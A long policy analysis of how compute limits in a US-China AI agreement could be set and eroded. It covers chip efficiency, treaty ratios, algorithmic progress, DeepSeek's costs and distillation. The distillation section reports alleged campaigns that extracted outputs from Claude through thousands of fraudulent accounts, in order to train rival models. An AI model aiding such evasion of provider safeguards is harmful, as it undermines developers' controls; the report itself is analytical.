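Huawei's CloudMatrix system does 1.7 times as much arithmetic as Nvidia's system but draws 3.9 times the power, so it uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation. 100 megawatts could run about 179 CloudMatrix systems, which would together do 5.4×10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, or 690 Nvidia systems, which would do 1.24×10<sup>20</sup>. A treaty that counted systems instead of chips or megawatts would favor China, because each Huawei system does more arithmetic.

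The CloudMatrix figures fit the estimates for the two data centers. Each Huawei chip accounts for about 1.5 kilowatts, both in the CloudMatrix and at Horinger. Each Nvidia processor accounts for about 2 kilowatts in the NVL72 and 2.15 at Colossus 2. This agreement supports the power figures but is little evidence of how much useful work the chips do, because both comparisons use the chips' theoretical speeds.

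Tom's Hardware expects Chinese buyers to care little about the extra power. They can't legally buy Nvidia's system, and electricity in some Chinese regions cost $56 a megawatt-hour in 2025, compared with a national average of about $91 in 2022. A power limit would make the extra power matter more, because every megawatt used by an inefficient system would be unavailable for anything else.

### Whether the gap is closing

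In 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that Chinese chips were catching up. The best Western chip was about ten times as fast as the best Chinese one in 2018, but by mid-2025 it was three times as fast, based on Nvidia's B200 and Huawei's 910C in 16-bit arithmetic. Newer comparisons are worse for Huawei. In 4-bit arithmetic, which developers use mainly to run finished models, Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950. Epoch AI expects this ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027 as Nvidia moves to Rubin.

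Huawei has since announced a faster schedule. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) reports that the company will release the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third. *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026) reports that this brings the 960DT forward by three quarters, and that Huawei says both chips will double performance. Huawei also promises to double computing speed again with the 970 in 2028 and the 980 in 2029. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR's 4-bit speed is twice what was expected.

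These are Huawei's claims about chips it has not yet released. If they are right, the gap in 2027 will be much smaller than 17.5, because that figure appears to compare Rubin with the 950. A chip twice as fast as the 950 would reduce the gap to about nine, and the 960PR might narrow it further.

Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300. Vendors tend to choose workloads and number formats that suit their new products, so multiplying Colossus 2's 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt by 5.4 would probably overstate the gain in training. But even a doubling would be a larger improvement than any power saving Huawei has announced. Huawei says that new optical parts will save over 550 kilowatts in each of its largest systems built with the 960 chip. Such a system has 15,488 chips, so the saving is about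 36 watts per chip, or roughly 2% of what each chip at Horinger uses.

Epoch AI's projections for the two sites also show the gap widening. It expects Colossus 2 to stay at about 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt in early 2027, while Horinger falls to about 400 in early 2028, when a new building with 950DTs opens. Colossus 2's advantage per megawatt would grow from 2.5-fold to threefold. Part of the change comes from the rating method, under which the 950DT rates lower than the 910C even though it supports 8-bit floating-point arithmetic and is about a third faster in it.

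In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) took the accelerated schedule into account and still thought Huawei was unlikely to catch up by 2030. So a treaty could not permanently correct a power limit by allowing China 2.5 times as many megawatts. The two governments would have to recalculate the allowance with each generation of chips, using specifications from the companies with the most to gain.

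### What each side could call fair

The imbalance is larger between countries than between sites. At the end of 2025, seven American companies held about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, while China held about 1.8 million, including an estimate for smuggled chips. If both countries had to stay under 1.8 million, the American companies would have to give up almost 89% of their computing power and China would give up none. Americans could fairly object that such a rule penalizes the country that invested more. Epoch AI estimates the cost of Colossus 2 alone at $35.8 billion.

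China could argue that the United States owes part of its lead to export controls. A freeze at present levels would make permanent a disadvantage that Washington imposed, supposedly to buy time. A trailing country would also give up its chance to overtake the leader, which may matter more to it than the chips it would have added.

On the other hand, China's position could get worse without a freeze. The American companies held about nine times China's stock of compute at the end of 2025, but in 2026 Nvidia will produce about 26 times as much computing speed as Huawei. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited higher estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, in which American output is between 43 and 111 times Huawei's. China also buys, rents and smuggles foreign chips, so its share of the world's compute has held up better than its own production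 would suggest. A Chinese government that expected to lose access to those chips might prefer an early freeze to a late one.

Chip quality matters less if the limit applies to each training run and is very low. At 50% utilization, Colossus 2 could reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about 15 minutes and Horinger in three and a half hours, so neither country would gain much from faster hardware. Reaching 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would take Colossus 2 about 10 days and Horinger about 145. The ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would treat the two countries fairly evenly in training, but the United States would still have far more chips for running its existing models.

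### Second place

In October 2026, Salib and Simon Goldstein argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if the deal would leave it permanently in second place. The leaders of several American AI companies had just called for a slowdown. Salib and Goldstein conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to secure a mutual deal.

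Pressure can make going without a deal worse for China, but it can't by itself make second place acceptable. It is more likely to work if the United States offers to lift restrictions in a deal that leaves China a way to catch up. Pressure also weakens as China replaces foreign chips with its own, so Washington has more to offer now than it may have in 2030.

Chinese commentators have been suspicious of American proposals to slow down AI. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who believe that Americans who want to slow AI and those who refuse both want to contain China and preserve American dominance. The experts also called for more coordination and open governance, so they were not rejecting every agreement. Their comments show which arguments Beijing is comfortable publishing, but they are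 not a negotiating position.

Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) reports a private remark that supports the same point. Its writer told a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." One unnamed person's remark is weak evidence, but it shows why American negotiators may want a different precedent.

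### The naval ratios of 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set openly unequal limits. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) each, Japan three-fifths as much (315,000 tons), and France and Italy 175,000 tons each. The American proposal started roughly from the strength of existing fleets, and the powers argued over how to count ships still under construction, much as governments today might argue over unfinished data centers.

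Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage and settled for 60%. American codebreakers had read its delegation's instructions and knew it would accept the lower figure. Japan also had good reasons to agree. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, believed Japan could not win a building race against a much richer country. In return, the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines, which made a smaller Japanese fleet safer in its own waters.

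So a weaker power can accept a lower limit if it expects to fall further behind without one and gets a security concession in return. For China, the equivalent might be relief from export controls or a guaranteed supply of chips. But many Japanese officers resented the ratio from the start, and Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, which expired at the end of 1936. The treaty also didn't limit the number of cruisers, and the navies began competing in cruisers instead.

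A ratio of five to three would be far more generous to China than the present balance of about nine to one. If China kept its 1.8 million H100-equivalents, the American companies would have to cut theirs from 15.7 million to 3 million. If the American companies kept all of theirs, China could grow to 9.4 million, more than five times its stock at the end of 2025. A ratio based on existing strength, as in 1922, would give China about a ninth of the American total, and Beijing would be very unlikely to sign that.

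The United States already caps sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China at half the number sold to American customers, according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right*. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* suggests making this kind of policy explicit by managing exports to preserve a fixed American advantage in both chip quality and quantity. It reports that Chinese companies have ordered more than two million H200s, which would more than double China's stock at the end of 2025.

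Such a ratio is easier to arrange than a treaty because the United States can set it alone, but China has not agreed to it and can work around it. Beijing has approved only some of the H200 imports, with conditions meant to keep its companies moving toward Chinese chips. The American ratio matters less as those companies install more Huawei chips in place of American ones.

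## How better algorithms lower the compute needed

Better algorithms let a country achieve more with the same number of operations, so a fixed compute limit becomes weaker every year. Researchers usually measure this gain in algorithmic efficiency by how much less compute a developer now needs to match an older result. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, developers could match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with 44 times fewer operations.

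### The decay formula

If a capability takes C operations today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then:

compute needed after t years = C ÷ g<sup>t</sup>

Suppose a capability now requires 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, which 96,000 H100-equivalents can perform in 120 days at 50% utilization. The table gives the FLOP needed for the same capability in later years and, in brackets, the number of H100-equivalents that could perform them in the same 120 days.

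| Years from now | g = 3 | g = 10 | g = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>27</sup> (96,000) | 10<sup>27</sup> (96,000) | 10<sup>27</sup> (96,000) |
| 1 | 3.3×10<sup>26</sup> (32,000) | 10<sup>26</sup> (9,600) | 5×10<sup>25</sup> (4,800) |
| 2 | 1.1×10<sup>26</sup> (11,000) | 10<sup>25</sup> (960) | 2.5×10<sup>24</sup> (240) |
| 3 | 3.7×10<sup>25</sup> (3,600) | 10<sup>24</sup> (96) | 1.3×10<sup>23</sup> (12) |

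The older standard estimate of g, the factor by which the compute needed falls each year, is 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, and one researcher estimates 20 for matching capabilities that others have already reached. A site for this project would drop below the estimated detection floor of 10,000 H100-equivalents after about two years if g is 3, one year if g is 10, and nine months if g is 20. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the compute needed shrinks.

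The formula assumes that g is the same every year and at every scale, which is doubtful. It also requires a value for C, which is unknown for any dangerous capability that no model yet has.

### Where the threefold figure comes from

The figure of three comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They used published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on a few standard collections of text, and started from a scaling law for prediction error:

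error = A ÷ N<sup>α</sup> + B ÷ D<sup>β</sup>

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. The equation represents better methods by multiplying N and D by factors that grow exponentially with the year, as though a newer model were larger and had more training data than it did. It was chosen from about 90 versions because it did well at predicting results left out of the fit. Since training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, the two growth factors together show how fast efficiency improved. The compute needed for a given error halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold fall each year.

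This figure is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only pretraining and its data end in 2023, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. It also assumes that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. According to Epoch AI, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that actual progress might have been up to nine times slower.

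### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured general capability instead of text prediction. Any one test soon becomes too easy to be informative, so they combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale. They then assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is the benefit of extra compute, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained by the same recipe, which gave an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of:

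g = e<sup>0.297 ÷ 0.168</sup> ≈ 6

The weak point is k, which is estimated from only twelve models in three families. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a g of about 4, while using only Llama 3.1 gives about 20.

Aaron Scher, the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement, used a simpler method in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* (2025). Scher grouped models from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten tests. For each level of performance, Scher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. As a check, Scher compared two models that the Chinese company Alibaba had released seven and a half months apart. The newer one performed better and took about a tenth as much compute to train.

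Some of Scher's lines are hard to believe, including one that falls 30,000-fold a year. A critic in the comments pointed out that newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and that many use more computing to answer each question, which doesn't count as training compute. But the critic agreed that threefold was too low for this kind of progress. The two also made similar forecasts of the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model a year after its release, with Scher expecting a 20-fold reduction and the critic about 13-fold.

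*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used a larger sample of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025. It separated the effects of training compute, release date and developer on scores in a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of that period, or about 3.5-fold a year. The compute needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell much more steeply. The leading developers needed about 1.3×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP at first and one-fiftieth as much by the end. With smaller developers included, the reduction was nearly 8,000-fold.

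Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular improvements instead of comparing existing models. Most changes made little difference. The large gain came from replacing the LSTM, an older design, with the Transformer, the design behind today's leading language models. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one, so its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the improvements since 2012 together reduced the compute needed 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, a tiny budget, the reduction might be only 20-fold. The 3,360-fold estimate relies on a long extrapolation, since the largest LSTM runs used roughly a hundred-thousandth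 of the compute in the 2023 budgets.

Patel and Han (2026, *Pretraining progress is mostly data*) trained small models on different combinations of training recipes and text, using one published recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the compute needed 12-fold over the whole period, while better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Moving from the 2019 recipe and text to those of 2025 cut the compute needed 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han think progress at the frontier is faster, because their largest runs used only 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and some improvements matter only in much larger runs.

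| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64, after a later update |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Capability on 38 tests | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| Scher | Matching earlier scores, 2023–2025 | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | 3.5-fold | None given |
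| Gundlach and colleagues | Text prediction, extrapolated from small runs | 2.1-fold | None given |
| Patel and Han | Ten easy tests, small runs | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including post-training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The narrow range for Patel and Han reflects only the noise in their own experiments. It doesn't allow for the difference between small models and large ones.

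### Why the estimates disagree

A developer matching an existing capability knows that the goal is achievable, can often read how others got there, and may train on a stronger model's answers. A developer at the frontier has none of this help. Scher's figure is for developers who are catching up, and Scher warns against reading it as the rate at which better algorithms advance the frontier.

Methods that track the model trained with the least compute at each performance level also capture differences between developers, which can look like progress over time. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to reach one level of performance. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with an estimated tenth of the compute. The gap arose because Anthropic was more efficient, not because algorithms improved tenfold in a week. Mertens and colleagues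 found that even models from the same company can differ 40-fold in how much performance they get from their compute.

If the best algorithmic improvements help large training runs most, measurements on small models will understate progress at the frontier, and small projects will gain less than frontier measurements suggest. Part of the apparent progress would then come from spending more on compute, which lets developers benefit from methods they already had. Comparing new models with an obsolete design can also be misleading. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever larger modern models can appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency over LSTMs while gaining nothing over ordinary Transformers.

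Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the measured gains came from better training data, though he saw signs that algorithms were starting to contribute more. Patel and Han found support for his claim about data in experiments on small models, but they suspect that careful filtering of text helps large models less.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that three sources give almost the same rate: the 2024 paper, a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold figure based on the price of using models. But the price reflects the cost of running a model, while the 2024 paper is about training one.

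A government therefore needs different values of g for different questions. It should plan for a g of about 10 or 20 when estimating how soon a rival could reproduce an existing model. A lower figure is probably better for estimating how soon a leading developer could go beyond existing models without more chips. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to compute, and the compute behind the top models in their data grew by a factor of nearly 5,000. So the evidence that a hardware limit would hold back a rival is considerably stronger when the rival is trying to get ahead than when it is trying to catch up.

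### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

DeepSeek-R1, which surprised Washington in January 2025, was about as good at reasoning as OpenAI's o1. Investors sold technology stocks, fearing that cheap Chinese models would threaten the leading American companies. That September, DeepSeek said that training R1 had cost $294,000 (CTV News, *China’s DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*). The figure is probably accurate, but it covers only the last part of the training.

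R1 is a further-trained version of the earlier model DeepSeek-V3. According to DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the extra training used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for about 198 hours on a preliminary version and 80 hours on R1 itself. Preparing example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total is about 147,000 chip-hours, or about $294,000 at $2 per chip-hour. This excludes DeepSeek's trial runs with a smaller model on other chips.

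The base model cost far more. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, reports that DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s for 55 days, at a cost of about $5.6 million. This is 2.7 million chip-hours, 18 times as many as the later stage. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token gives:

6 × (37×10<sup>9</sup>) × (14.8×10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 3.3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP

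MIRI estimates that R1 took about 4×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in total. The $5.6 million covers only one successful run and excludes the experiments that came before it. At other companies, such experiments have used most of the research compute.

DeepSeek's low costs also broke less with the past than they seemed to. The same review puts the cost of training GPT-4, which came out 21 months before V3, at $50 million to $100 million, or 9 to 18 times that of V3. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites trends in which computing gets about 1.3 times cheaper each year and algorithms get three times more efficient. At those rates, the cost of training an equally capable model would fall 11-fold over 21 months. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek did somewhat better than the trend, but not by enough to show that compute had stopped mattering. By the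 measure of Mertens and colleagues, DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers do, while Microsoft, which has specialized in small models, gets about 60 times as much.

The chip count, 2,048, is more troubling for a hardware trigger. At one kilowatt each, the chips draw about 2 megawatts, well under the estimated 10 megawatts needed for detection. A foreign government relying on satellites could have missed this training run even if it knew what to look for. Sales records would have given it a better chance, since Nvidia made the chips. The run would have broken a ban on training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but not one set at 10<sup>25</sup>.

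### More developers, and more capable ones

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to a standard level of accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a developer who spends the same amount as before gets a better model.

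Pilz, Heim and Brown give the example of a large company, a smaller company and an individual, none of whom can yet train a model with some new capability. As efficiency improves, the large company becomes able to train one first, then the smaller company, and eventually the individual. But by then the large company has a better model. The companies that spend most on compute should therefore usually be the first to encounter a dangerous capability, and others will follow after a delay.

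The decay formula gives a rough estimate of that delay. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute can match the leader's present model after about four years if g is 3, two years if g is 10, and 18 months if g is 20. The seven largest American owners held about nine times China's compute at the end of 2025. If both sides devoted the same share to a single run, the American lead would be two years if g is 3 and slightly less than one year if g is 10.

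The access effect causes a fixed compute threshold to miss projects, because more and more states and companies can reproduce a known dangerous capability using less compute than the threshold. A deterrent threat against one rival then does little good, because the threatening state has to worry about countries it never warned and may not have monitored.

The performance effect weakens a fixed threshold even against a single rival that obeys it. Suppose Washington threatens to respond to any run above 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and Beijing always stays just below. If g is 10, Beijing's run next year could be as capable as one of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would be today. Washington would have no violation or new construction to point to.

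However, the performance effect is a reason to start with the largest projects. If new dangers appear there first, a high threshold initially covers the right developers and gives governments some time to prepare for the dangers to spread. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest building defenses in that time, for instance by using the strongest models to find software flaws before people can exploit them with weaker models. They doubt that this would work in every field. Attackers may have the advantage in biology, and some useful biological models need very little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP to train, so no threshold in the current proposals would cover it.

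The delay could be longer than the formula suggests because the leaders keep increasing their spending and no longer publish many of their best methods. It could also end at once if a company releases a model's parameters or thieves steal them, since others can then use the model without a training cluster. DeepSeek published R1's parameters, and by September 2025 people had downloaded the model 10.9 million times from one site, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

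If the best improvements work mainly at large scale, the access effect is weaker than these calculations imply. Small projects would gain less from new methods than large ones, and a limit on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, so a hardware threshold would work better. But the 50-fold and 8,000-fold reductions that Mertens and colleagues found were for small models, so small projects have clearly gained a lot, whether from algorithms, data or other models' answers.

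### AI systems that improve algorithms

All these estimates describe progress that people made with limited help from AI. If AI systems take over the research, g could rise. Doubling the pace of progress would raise a g of 10 to 100, and the 96,000-chip project would need 960 chips after one year instead of two.

The research organization Forethought argues in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* that a much larger change could come from AI systems that do AI research. They improve the software, which makes them better or more numerous, and the cycle repeats without any new chips. Whether it speeds up or dies out depends on how hard further improvements are to find. If doubling all the research done so far more than doubles efficiency, progress accelerates. Epoch AI reports that published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold.

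Forethought expects two obstacles to slow the cycle: a fixed supply of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new generation can take months. It thinks AI researchers could find ways around both, partly because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about shortages of training data. Patel and Han's results give this some support. Many past improvements in data came from trying a different collection of text and testing the resulting model, which an automated researcher could do.

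Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's review, is more skeptical, because improvements that work only at large scale are hard to find without large runs. He cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small tests and then fail in big ones. Ho still sees about a 15% chance that automated research will make software 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP to train in January would take 10<sup>22</sup> by December, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week.

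There is little direct evidence that AI has already raised g. MIRI cites anecdotal reports that AI is beginning to significantly speed up development inside companies, and notes that OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Ho and colleagues found that the capabilities of leading models grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. They link this to the arrival of reasoning models, a new training method, rather than to automated research.

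Their method could also help a foreign government notice a later acceleration. In simulations, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, using only test scores. But it also gave false alarms in 38% of the simulations that had no acceleration. It also depends on scores that companies choose to publish, so a state that kept its best models secret could be well into an acceleration before outsiders had any scores to analyze.

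## Distillation and stolen models

Besides using better algorithms, a state can save compute by starting from a model that someone else has trained. It can train its own model on the other model's answers, steal the finished model, or download one that its developer has published. A rival government that watched only for large training runs could miss the state's progress in any of these cases.

### From teacher to student

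In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains another model, the student, on the answers. The answers often include step-by-step reasoning, so the student also learns how to approach a problem. According to CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a teacher can also clean up a student's training data or grade its attempts during reinforcement learning. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions that cost less to run.

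In January 2025 DeepSeek used answers from R1 to train several Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba had already pretrained. Distilling R1, which itself took about 4×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, takes around 4 billion tokens of answers, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, one pass through those answers with the 32-billion-parameter student takes:

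6 × (32×10<sup>9</sup>) × (4×10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 7.7×10<sup>20</sup> FLOP

Sixteen H100s, the most that MIRI's draft agreement allows outside a monitored facility, could do this in about 13 hours. But Alibaba had already pretrained the student, a Qwen2.5 model, on up to 18 trillion tokens. For a model of its size, that would take about 3.5×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, nearly as much as R1 took.

The table gives scores on two sets of mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

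| Model | Compute before distillation | Distillation | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 4×10<sup>24</sup> | None | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 3.5×10<sup>24</sup> | 7.7×10<sup>20</sup> | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 1.5×10<sup>24</sup> | 3.4×10<sup>20</sup> | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 7.6×10<sup>23</sup> | 1.7×10<sup>20</sup> | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
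| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 1.6×10<sup>23</sup> | 3.6×10<sup>19</sup> | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

A ban at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would cover R1 but not the student with 7 billion parameters, which scores almost as well on MATH. That student does much worse on GPQA, where the smallest student scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The largest student keeps most of R1's ability on all three tests, but producing it saved hardly any compute overall.

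Epoch AI finds that the pretraining compute saved by distillation also varies by benchmark, with a several-fold saving on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. For broad ability, it tentatively guesses several-fold. In one of its examples, the open model Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only part of the reason. If a rival could cut compute sixfold this way, matching a model that took 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP would require about 16,000 H100-equivalents for 120 days instead of 96,000. That is still above the estimated detection floor of 10,000, but better algorithms could soon bring it below.

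### What American companies and officials allege

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. The first large figures came in February 2026, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of 28.8 million more in about six weeks. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026) collects Anthropic's figures, which are minimums and cover different periods:

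| Company | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, estimates that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is at most 3% of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data, which is too little to replace a pretraining dataset but a lot for later training. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on 6.4 billion tokens. But DeepSeek, the company most associated with distillation, accounts for only about 1% of those exchanges. Lambert also calls the effect of the campaigns "very mixed" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, and notes that companies mostly use distillation to process data they already have.

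The American government has made broader claims. A White House memorandum in April 2026 described "industrial-scale campaigns," mainly from China. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) added StepFun and Z.ai to the four companies above. It called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and said the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

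Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before either model was public, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions, but the advisory doesn't say so. These inconsistencies don't refute the main allegation, but a government should want better evidence before acting on such an allegation.

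The three companies that Anthropic named in February had not responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce called the September allegations groundless. The ministry said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and it threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. After the accusation against Alibaba, Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*).

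### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the company of distilling Claude Fable 5 but presented no evidence that K3 had been trained on Fable 5's answers, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had been public for only two weeks before K3's launch, and joked that Moonshot must therefore have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS," in a post quoted by Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

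Fifteen days is almost certainly too short to pretrain a model as large as K3, but it is long enough for a late stage of training. Suppose K3 uses 100 billion of its parameters for each token. Training it on 10 billion tokens of answers would take 6×10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could complete in under two hours. Xian's reply therefore counters the charge that K3 is a copy of Fable 5, but Moonshot could still have used some of Fable 5's answers near the end of training.

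李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited the company's own model design. 李 also reports that Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticized K3's release, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thought distillation from Claude was clearly involved but "nothing close to the whole story," and attributed many of the gains to the model's size. In late September, OpenAI itself accused Moonshot of distilling OpenAI's models on a wide scale, according to Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

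All of this is consistent with Moonshot having both distilled American models and done a very large training run. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad, which it would hardly have needed to do if distillation could replace them. A project like K3 might still have set off a hardware trigger, though anyone judging the model by the size of its training run would have underestimated what it could do.

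### Whether followers stay behind

A student model learns from answers its teacher can already give, and its developer usually has to wait until the teacher is available to customers. Epoch AI therefore thinks that distillation helps a company catch up, but that the company would need better methods of its own to pass the leaders. It guesses that a company with a tenth of the leaders' compute could shrink the gap several-fold by distilling, but not close it. Distillation could still make it easier to overtake the leaders later, because it would leave the company more chips for new research.

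The record so far mostly supports this. On Epoch AI's index of general capability, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. SCSP puts Fable 5 at 163 points on the index and K3 at 158. The gap between the two countries' best models grew from about three points when R1 came out to about nine that November. According to the American agencies, several Chinese companies were distilling American models that same year.

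Followers lag less on some skills than on others. K3 was the first open model to top a ranking for building web pages, and Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivaled its own Claude Mythos at hacking. But K3 was far behind the frontier in mathematics and in an independent British test of hacking, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of this pattern comes from distillation. Whatever the cause, a government that mainly feared cyberattacks could not rely on a seven-month average lead.

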